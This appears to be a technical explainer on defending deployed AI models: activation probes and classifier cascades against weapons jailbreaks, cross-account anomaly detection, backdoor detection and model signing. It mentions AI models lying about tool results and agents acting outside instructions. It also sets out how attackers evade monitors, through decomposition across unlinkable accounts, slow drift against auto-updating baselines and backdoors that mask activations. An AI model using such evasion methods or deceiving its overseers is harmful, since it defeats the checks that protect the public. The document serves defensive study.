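Suppose fifteen tokens have logits of −4 and one has a logit of 12. That token alone would give a probability of almost 1, but the average logit is −3, which gives a probability of about 0.05. If every logit in a passage is 3, the average is also 3 and the probability is about 0.95. Averaging over far fewer or far more than 16 tokens worked less well. In live use, the software replaces the 16-token window with a running average that it moves slightly towards each new logit, so it stores only one number.

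Training on whole conversations causes another problem. Each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the live probe has to score every token before the model has written the rest. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, after which only one turns to weapons. An ordinary training method penalises the probe wherever its score disagrees with the label, so it would push the lesson's score up in one exchange and down in the other. The probe would settle on about 0.5 for a harmless passage.

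Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe's score is highest. The total penalty for an exchange, known as the loss, is

L = Σ wₜ × ℓₜ, with wₜ = exp(mₜ/τ) / Σ exp(mₛ/τ)

Here ℓₜ is the ordinary penalty at token t, which is −ln σ(mₜ) if the label is harmful and −ln(1 − σ(mₜ)) if it is harmless. The sum in the denominator covers every scored position s, so the weights add up to 1. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1. The loss is called softmax-weighted because these weights are a softmax.

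For example, if an exchange has three scored positions with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the label is harmful, the two low scores hardly count, and the loss is 0.06 instead of the 2.7 that a plain average would give. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the probe to raise its score for the harmless opening. If the label is harmless, the high score accounts for almost all of the loss, which is 3.0 instead of 1.0. A streaming filter needs this heavy penalty for confident false alarms because a single one cuts off the rest of the answer.

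The researchers compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get weapons information. Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it further. Using activations from every layer also lowered the rate, to about 1.4%. That was better than the cascade's smaller classifier and nearly as good as its larger one, which Anthropic had adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

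These were recorded attacks, so nobody had adapted them to beat the probe. An attack also counted as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point in the answer, even though a user could already have read the text before the flag. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate.

### The January 2026 production system

Anthropic's production system combines the probe with the larger classifier. The probe checks every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier adapted from Haiku 4.5, then combines the two logits:

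final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives an escalated exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the classifier instead gives it 1, the final score is 1.1 + 0.45 = 1.55. With an illustrative final threshold of 0, the system would let the first exchange through and block the second. Including the probe's score makes use of evidence the classifier may have missed, since the two make partly different errors.

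Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the live service to see what it would do. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second check cleared about 99% of the traffic the probe escalated. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all the test questions.

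| System | Computing cost, relative to separate filters | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The computing figures compare the filters with each other and exclude the computation needed to run Claude. Anthropic says the production system adds about 1% to total computation. This roughly fits the 2025 figure, since 3.5% of 23% is 0.8%.

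The cascade formula explains most of the last step. The probe itself uses almost no compute, so C is approximately e × c₂, or 0.055c₂, compared with 0.43c₂ for the earlier cascade. The new arrangement therefore needs about one-eighth of the compute, in line with the reported figures.

Refusals fell from 0.38% in the 2025 system to the 0.073% shown in the table, which comes from a later version of the same two-filter design. Much of the improvement therefore happened before Anthropic changed the design. The production system refuses slightly more traffic than the two-stage cascade did.

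These refusal rates are not the same as false-positive rates, because some of the refused exchanges were presumably real attempts to get weapons information. The production system therefore refused at most 0.050% of all traffic by mistake. The refusal rate also does not measure how many harmful exchanges got through.

Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs sometimes created effective jailbreaks during their development work. An accurate classifier does not help if the application fails to send it part of the answer or ignores its result. They recommend testing the system end to end, since testing the classifier alone would miss such faults.

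### OpenAI's monitor for biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a similar two-tier arrangement for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. Fast classifiers, some of which work on the model's activations, first check whether a message belongs to one of these subjects. If any classifier flags the message, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides which category of OpenAI's list of threats the answer falls into, if any, and blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

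The main difference from Anthropic's system is that OpenAI's fast classifiers first check for a subject, whereas Anthropic trained its probe to detect harmful exchanges. A student's question about how vaccines work should score low on Anthropic's probe but may go to OpenAI's reasoning model because it is about biology. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising harm, so a topic classifier may miss fewer dangerous exchanges, but it also sends more harmless ones to the second check, which takes more compute.

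A reasoning model is easier to update than an ordinary classifier, but it is not necessarily more accurate. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has added activation classifiers that can interrupt an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the answer, which then resumes or ends. This limits how much of a harmful answer the user can read before the check finishes, but it also pauses some harmless answers. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because the activation patterns differ.

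SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological threats, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures cover the model and its filters together, so they don't show how much the two-tier monitor contributed. They also can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.050%, because a test made up of biology questions is much harder than ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology.

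A later test better separated the effects of the layers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of OpenAI's next flagship model, including one with the external biology classifiers switched off. An early version without those classifiers rarely refused test requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout the tests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

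Without the filters, this weakness might have reached the public if nobody had found it before release. It also arose in a newer model, which might have been expected to refuse at least as well as earlier ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a similar finding from OpenAI, which saw both models' resistance to jailbreaks get worse and then changed their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

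OpenAI also runs a monitor on GPT-6 Astra that looks for agents acting outside their instructions. It reviews the model's written reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause or end the conversation. Unlike with a filter that blocks answers, the agent doesn't wait for the monitor's verdict, so OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. For actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, it is safer to check the arguments before the tool runs.

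### Harm assembled from harmless pieces

An exchange classifier judges a request and its answer within one conversation. Someone who wants forbidden help can split it into parts that each have an innocent use, ask for them in separate conversations, and put the answers together afterwards. If each answer is harmless by itself, the classifier is right to allow it. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because the operator would have to refuse the same innocent questions from everyone else.

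OpenAI notes in its assessment of cyberattacks that a user can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. In the logs that Talos examined, splitting a task across sessions often worked, which suggests that attackers already do something similar. To detect this, a provider has to connect separate conversations, and that becomes difficult when the same person uses several accounts or several companies' models.

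How much this weakens an output filter depends on what the attacker needs. For biological weapons, OpenAI is less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker would need repeated help with problems specific to their work. Such questions are harder to strip of their context, and each one gives the monitor another chance to flag the account. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis, and it applies less to an attacker who already has the expertise and needs only one fact.

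### Other subjects and open-weight models

Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their results give no reason to expect the same classifiers to stop fraud or requests for malicious software, because nobody trained them to. Each new subject needs its own rules, examples, thresholds and red-teaming. False positives from separate filters also add up. If ten such filters each refused a different 0.05% of traffic, together they would refuse 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues say that a smaller increase in refusals limited the use of the 2025 system.

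Some subjects are also much harder to filter than others. Few people need detailed instructions for a nerve agent, but security staff often have to write a working attack to prove that a flaw in their own software is real. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of a set of such tasks under a programme for vetted defenders, but only 2.4% with standard access. The standard safeguards blocked nearly all of the work that the model was evidently able to do.

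Providers can reduce the effect of filters on harmless users by falling back to a less capable model, as Anthropic does for some flagged requests to Claude Fable 5.1. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it said the model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before and could inconvenience harmless users. It therefore gave users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, an easy way to retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

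All of these filters depend on the provider running the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files and run them elsewhere. The developer may publish a guard model or a probe with the model, but a user who wants harmful answers can leave it out. The remaining defences are the model's safety training, which further training can weaken, and any gaps in its knowledge where the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data.

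An output filter can still protect a service built on an open-weight model. If a bank runs such a model for its customers, they cannot switch off the filter that checks replies for account numbers, because the bank controls the computers. The filter has no effect on anyone who runs their own copy of the model.

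## Detecting unusual use across sessions and accounts

Anomaly detection compares an account's activity with a record of normal use, so it can catch misuse in which no single exchange looks harmful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed that users were being deceived or charged.

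Some signs of misuse appear only across many exchanges, so a filter that checks each exchange separately will miss them. An account may send thousands of nearly identical prompts, or move over several weeks from general questions about a subject to detailed help with it. Accounts that look unrelated may share a payment card or become active at the same moments. An agent may also make tool calls that are each permitted but occur in an unusual order. The delivery assistant described earlier normally searches the inbox, reads a message and writes to the supplier. If it instead reads a message, lists every file in the document store and then writes to a new address, it may be following a planted instruction.

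### From a log entry to a suspension

The operator first chooses features, which are the quantities to measure. For an account, these might include requests per hour, the share of requests that the filters flag, and the ratio of input text to output text.

Features that seem obvious to monitor can be poor indicators of risk. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and gave each a risk score. An attacker's technical skill and the number of different attack techniques each correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). The group with the highest possible score used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it used software that let an AI agent carry out one stage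 of an attack after another with little human help. A monitor that counted techniques would have missed this, but measuring the order and speed of the steps might have caught it.

The operator then measures the same features over a period of normal use to get a baseline. A single baseline for all accounts would be too broad, because a company's coding agent can make more requests in an hour than a student makes in a year. It is better to compare an account with similar accounts or with its own past, though a new account has no past. Several people may also share one account. Anthropic found an account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. A baseline for the whole account would have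 mixed that customer's work with everyone else's.

Software then scores each departure from the baseline, and investigators review the cases that score above a threshold. Investigators also get leads from elsewhere. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its enforcement team, outside partners and public sources as sources of leads, along with its own detection tools.

The operator can then slow the account with a rate limit, ask for proof of identity, suspend the account, or report it to the authorities and other companies. A rate limit suits an uncertain case because it only slightly inconveniences a harmless user. Suspending accounts one at a time does little to stop someone who has thousands, so Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against them all together.

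### Scoring a single event and a slow change

The simplest score is the number of standard deviations between a measurement and its average. It works badly when features normally rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes these relationships into account:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of measured features, μ is the list of their baseline averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With only two features, a and b standard deviations from their averages and with a correlation of r, the formula becomes

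D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose daily requests and daily tool calls have a correlation of 0.9. For an account two standard deviations above average on both, D² is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 ≈ 4.2, so the distance is about 2.1. For an account two standard deviations above average on requests but two below on tool calls, D² is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80, so the distance is about 8.9. Taken separately, the measurements are equally unusual in both accounts, but heavy use with hardly any tool calls is a very rare combination. It might come from someone collecting answers in bulk, or from a customer with an unusual product.

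A distance for one day will miss an account that changes slowly. A cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for checking factory output, adds up small departures:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

The value zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which day t exceeds the baseline. The monitor subtracts the allowance k every day so that ordinary variation does not build up, and it raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a limit, h. If k is 0.5 and h is 5, an account that settles at one standard deviation above its baseline would never reach a daily threshold of three, but it adds 0.5 to the sum each day and sets off the alarm on day 11. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period beforehand does not delay the alarm.

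Even a sensible limit produces many false alarms at a large provider. If the daily values are independent and follow a normal distribution, these settings give a false alarm on an ordinary account about once in 930 days. With a million active accounts, that is more than a thousand false alarms a day. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real attackers.

### Twelve flags in one account or in twelve

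The operator can also count how often the filters flag an account. Suppose that they flag 0.05% of ordinary requests, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system refused in the shadow deployment described earlier. An account that makes 2,000 requests then expects one flag. If flags occur independently, the chance of twelve or more is

P(N ≥ 12) = Σ e⁻¹/n! for n = 12, 13, 14, … ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰

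or about once in a billion such accounts. The operator can set a much lower threshold. Among a million ordinary accounts of this size, about 3,700 would have five or more flags by chance, but only about ten would have eight or more.

Flags are not really independent, though. Someone who teaches computer security will ask about attacks every week and may collect twelve flags in a term without doing anything wrong. The calculation shows that the account does not belong to an ordinary user, but an investigator still has to find out why.

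If ordinary use produces an average of one flag per 2,000 requests, twelve accounts with 2,000 requests and one flag each look normal, both individually and combined. But one attacker could instead have divided 2,000 requests among the twelve accounts. Each account would then have about 167 requests, and about 8% of ordinary accounts that size would have a flag, so none would stand out. Together they would have twelve flags where the operator would expect one, but the operator can see this only after working out that the accounts belong together.

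Some monitors try to link requests by their content. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) introduced one that looks for clusters of harmful requests across independent conversations, but attackers still often evaded it by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. *TwinGate* (2026) reports much better detection than earlier methods in traffic that the provider cannot trace to particular users. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) then tested ten policies, including *TwinGate*, against attackers whose accounts the provider could not connect. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too much.

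When an attacker splits a harmful request into pieces, ordinary users ask for the same pieces, and the provider cannot see who combines the answers. Sun and colleagues prove that a useful defence is possible against a fixed attack if harmless requests come from recognisable, long-standing customers and the attacker's come from new accounts. The defence fails if harmless requests also come from new accounts, or if the attacker can keep retrying. They conclude that providers need more than better analysis of the requests, such as reliable links between identities or a real cost for opening a new account.

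### Anomalies inside the model

In the Mahalanobis distance, x can also be a model's activations, with μ and Σ estimated from safe conversations. Unlike the probes described earlier, which learn from labelled examples of harm, an anomaly detector needs only safe examples, so it might flag a new kind of attack.

Where labelled examples exist, anomaly detection has so far been less accurate than detectors trained on them. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, compared detectors on six models using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Mahalanobis distance, an anomaly detection method, scored between 0.76 and 0.91, and a probe trained on unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

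Because safe conversations do not all cluster around one average, Chen and colleagues converted the activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. They then grouped the safe examples into clusters and measured how far a new text lay from the nearest one, using only the features that safe texts activate most often. This raised the score on five of the six models, to 0.94 at best, but lowered it on the largest.

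A fairer test of the idea uses harms that are missing from the training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own guard models on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about the results of tool calls. With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard with 9 billion parameters caught 38.8% of the unfamiliar failures on average. Adding a Mahalanobis score raised this to 44.8%. The share of jailbreaks caught rose from 46.3% to 64.7%, but the combination still caught less than 10% of the conversations in which the model lied about its tools, and less than 2% of those with insecure code.

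Adding the detector also caused many false positives in an unfamiliar language. When the researchers had harmless conversations translated into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, while the combination flagged 98.4%. The detector had correctly identified Swahili as new, but new input is not necessarily harmful. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to its baseline cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught. Feng and colleagues argue from this that developers can easily remove such false positives, but someone has to notice the problem first, and 7.6% is still far above the 1% that the threshold was meant to allow.

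Activations can also reveal a backdoor, because the model may process an input differently when the trigger is present. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports that the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.94 on a small language model with a simple trigger. The AUROC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing, when the trigger depended on the meaning of the text, and to 0.66 when the model had been trained to keep its activations looking normal.

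Their alternative makes many small random changes to the model's weights, rather than examining activations, and records how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts a given answer. The loss on a normal input tends to rise and fall with the loss on a set of trusted examples, because both depend on the same parts of the model, but the match is much weaker for inputs that set off a backdoor. This method scored at least 0.98 in every language-model test, the largest of which used a model with 8 billion parameters. It needs many runs of the model, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it in a cascade, after an activation check that takes little compute and has a low threshold.

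### Campaigns that providers have reported

Companies' own reports are the main evidence of how monitoring works in practice. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks, and attributed the operation to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The group's software split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and its operators claimed to work for security companies.

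The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Investigators then found several operations per second, too many for a person to have directed each one, and much more data going into the model than text coming out. The imbalance between input and output showed that Claude was analysing stolen information. The investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them.

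Coordination between accounts revealed a different kind of misuse. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and competitors can use it to copy abilities without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a busy programmer.

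The accounts looked much more unusual as a group than individually. Those linked to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses and request metadata, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. The people running the accounts had tried to avoid detection. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with requests from unrelated customers.

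The copying continued despite detection. According to Anthropic's September count, operators linked to Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 each. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

Other companies sometimes supply the first clue. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, which suggests that its own monitoring had not yet singled out the accounts. A messaging service can see the victims' side of a scam, while a model provider may see only requests for friendly messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses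 of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models for different parts of an operation. The dating-app studio also used another company's model, to suggest replies for its paid human workers.

These reports describe successes and omit the information needed to calculate a detection rate, and none of the companies can count the campaigns it missed. Neither the espionage report nor the February report on copying gives a start date for the activity, so readers can't work out how long detection took. The espionage report also omits the number of accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still totalled over 13 million exchanges. The attributions are also Anthropic's own findings about its competitors.

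Trends in these data are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and they had chosen accounts with enough detail to analyse.

### Late alarms and moving baselines

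Monitoring across sessions needs several events before it can find a pattern, so some harm may happen first. Much of it is also offline, examining stored records after the user already has the answer. A ban can stop further requests but cannot take back 151 million answers or undo an intrusion. Anthropic lists offline monitoring as a separate layer beside the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.

A new model makes normal use harder to define. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also rush to try new models, so a sudden change in use just after a release is weak evidence of misuse. If the new model writes longer answers or calls more tools, the old averages no longer apply. Probes and other detectors that read activations have to be rebuilt for each model. Until the operator has collected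 enough ordinary traffic on the new model, it has to accept more false alarms or a looser threshold.

If the baseline updates automatically, an attacker can avoid detection by increasing activity slowly. Suppose the operator recalculates an account's average every week, and the attacker increases activity by 0.4 standard deviations a week. The account is then never more than 0.4 standard deviations above its latest baseline. With an allowance of 0.5, the cumulative sum stays at zero, although after a year the activity is about 21 standard deviations above where it started. Keeping an older baseline would reveal the increase, but it would also flag customers whose business has grown.

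### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

All of these methods depend on records of what people do, and the text of their conversations is the most sensitive part. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their prompts and answers. Anthropic lists abuse of this arrangement as one way researchers linked to hostile states evaded its controls. It argues that safe access to advanced biology will require information about accounts and institutions, and enough stored data to identify misuse, because a filter cannot determine a researcher's intent from the text alone.

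To support this, the company searched 30 days of activity linked to such states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science.

The same report shows how much such logs can reveal. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. In this traffic, its investigators found surveillance data about an individual, internal company code and working passwords. The customers thought they were using another company's model and had no way of knowing that Anthropic would receive their requests.

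Providers can reduce the conflict by storing measurements instead of text. The cumulative sum and the twelve-flag test need only times, counts and filter scores, which providers can store under a code instead of the customer's name. They can also delete most conversations quickly and keep flagged ones longer, with strict limits on who may read those.

Analysts can also look for patterns without seeing individual conversations. In Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, a model summarises conversations without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Differential privacy adds random noise to published totals, which mathematically guarantees that one person's data hardly affects them. Both methods are better suited to finding a large network of accounts than a single attacker, because they are designed to stop any one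 person from standing out.

Stored measurements have a different weakness because the provider must decide in advance what to measure. If a new kind of misuse is discovered later, investigators cannot calculate a new feature from deleted text. They also need the text to distinguish a security teacher from an attacker when both have twelve flags. Keeping only flagged conversations would let them make that distinction, but it would probably have preserved very little from the dating apps, where individual exchanges contained almost nothing for a filter to flag.

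## How model signing works

Many operators run models trained by other organisations and downloaded from public hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on these hubs shows whether an uploaded model is the one its developers meant to release. The files may then pass through mirrors and a company's internal storage, and someone could replace them at any point.

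Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, describes how a tampered model can go undetected on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. Each time the operator starts another copy of the model, a small program downloads the model's files from storage. Kubernetes can check the signatures on ordinary programs before it starts them, but the model arrives after those checks. If an intruder has replaced the files, the service starts normally and runs the wrong model. Insiders can also tamper with models. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

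Model signing lets an operator detect such changes with two older techniques from cryptography, digests and digital signatures.

### Digests

Hashing a file produces a digest, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size, even a 140 GB model, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

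A good hash function makes it impractical to find two files with the same digest, or a file that produces a chosen digest. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible digests, so an attacker could not keep altering a model until its digest happened to match the original's.

An operator who knows a model's correct digest can check each download by computing its digest and comparing the two. But if the correct digest appears on the same page as the model, an intruder who can replace the model can probably replace the digest too. A signature solves this problem by tying the digest to its publisher.

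### Signatures

To sign files, a publisher creates two related keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows how this is possible. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a digest of 5, the publisher raises it to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 5⁷ is 78,125, the signature is 14. Anyone can check it by raising 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the digest. If someone had altered the file and its digest were now 6, the check would fail.

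Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of that size. Model-signing software generally uses elliptic-curve keys, which rely on different arithmetic, but the signer still signs with a private key and the verifier still checks the signature with the matching public key.

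### The OpenSSF format, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped to develop it. In June 2025 the group published the file format as a standard, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Signing a model takes five steps:

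1. The software computes a digest of each file in the model's folder. By default, it skips only the files that the version-control program Git keeps for its own use.
2. It lists the path and digest of every file in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard structure for claims about software. The statement also has room for other information, such as a description of the model.
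4. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature in a single envelope.
5. It adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. The result, known as a Sigstore bundle, is one small file that the publisher stores beside the model.

To verify the model, the operator's software first checks that the signature on the statement is valid and comes from the expected publisher. It then recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with those in the manifest.

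One signature covers the whole manifest to prevent unsafe combinations of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that if each file were signed separately, users could mix files from different versions of a model, and each file would still pass its own check. Packing everything into one archive would also prevent this, but users would have to download and hash the entire archive even if they needed only part of it. With a manifest, they can check just the files they use. Because the signature is kept in its own file, developers don't have to change existing model formats to include it.

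In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends signing a model as soon as possible after the developer creates it, and verifying the signature immediately after download and again just before loading. A signature made only at publication would not reveal that an insider had altered the model between the end of training and its release.

### One changed byte

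Suppose a model has three files, and someone changes a single byte of the weights on a mirror. The operator downloads the model and computes the digests (shortened and invented here):

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest the operator computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e…04b9 | e83a…5f12 | Different |
| Configuration | 19d4…a6c0 | 19d4…a6c0 | Same |
| Tokenizer | b250…77e3 | b250…77e3 | Same |

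The signature check succeeds because the attacker has not touched the signed statement. The comparison of digests then fails for the weights, and the software rejects the whole model. It would also reject the model if the download had damaged one byte or if the attacker had substituted a completely different model, so the operator can't tell from a failed comparison what went wrong.

The attacker could also update the manifest with the new digest of the weights. All three digests would then match, but the signature check would fail because the signature belongs to the original manifest. If the attacker signed the new manifest with another key, both the signature and the digests would be correct. Only the identity check would catch this, so the operator has to specify whose signature to accept.

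The attacker's last option is to delete the signature, which is easy for anyone who controls the storage. Kliukovkin's proposal to add signature checks to KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, therefore includes a strict mode in which a model does not start if its signature is missing or the verification software crashes. The attacker can still keep the service offline by deleting the signature, but Kliukovkin considers that better than running an unverified model. A second mode issues a warning but starts the model anyway. Kliukovkin intends it for a limited period while operators add signatures to their existing models, and does not count it as protection.

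### Keys, certificates and login identities

A valid signature is useful only if the verifier knows whose it is. The OpenSSF format supports several ways to establish this.

The simplest method is to sign with a long-lived key. The publisher gives its public key to users, who keep it and use it to check every new release. They have to trust that they received the right key and that nobody has stolen the private one. CoSAI warns that attackers can use a leaked key to sign malicious files, and cites the SolarWinds incident as an example. Such signatures look just like the publisher's own, and the publisher may not know they exist.

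An organisation can instead use a certificate, a document in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a named organisation. The verifier must then trust the authority but doesn't need to collect a key from each publisher. The organisation must still protect its private key, and the authority could issue a certificate to an impostor.

NVIDIA signs models with its own private key and publishes the matching certificate. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, signature and certificate from NVIDIA. An intruder who controlled all three downloads could replace them together. Operators can reduce this risk by using a certificate they obtained earlier to check later releases.

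Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the publisher first proves its identity by logging in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or by using the identity of an automated training job. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to this identity and is valid only long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record from which entries can't be removed unnoticed.

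The verifier specifies the identity and login provider it expects. The certificate has usually expired by the time of verification, but the log entry's timestamp shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was still valid.

The log uses a tree of digests to make old entries hard to change. It computes a digest of each entry, combines the digests in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. Changing any entry would change this final digest. Sigstore proves that an entry is in the log by supplying the neighbouring digest at each level, which the verifier uses to recompute the final one. A proof needs three neighbouring digests in a log of eight entries, and only about 30 in a log of a billion. The bundle stored with the model includes this proof.

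| Method | What the verifier must trust | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | That the public key is genuine and the private key is still secret | Sign with the stolen key until users stop accepting it |
| Organisation's certificate | The certificate authority, and the organisation's protection of its key | Sign until the certificate expires or users learn that it is no longer valid |
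| Sigstore | The login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and log, and the security of the publisher's account | Sign while in control of the account, but every signature appears in the log |

Sigstore requires trust in more parties, but the publisher has no permanent key to lose. Someone who takes over the publisher's account can still sign a model, but the publisher can find out as long as someone monitors the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) therefore advises signers to check the log for unexpected uses of their identity. An organisation can also run a private version of Sigstore. For clusters without an internet connection, Kliukovkin's design uses keys or certificates instead.

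### Hashing very large files

The signature covers only the short statement, so signing takes about the same time for any model. Hashing takes longer because the software has to read every byte of the weights. Each step of SHA-256 also depends on the previous one, so several processors cannot share the work of hashing a single file.

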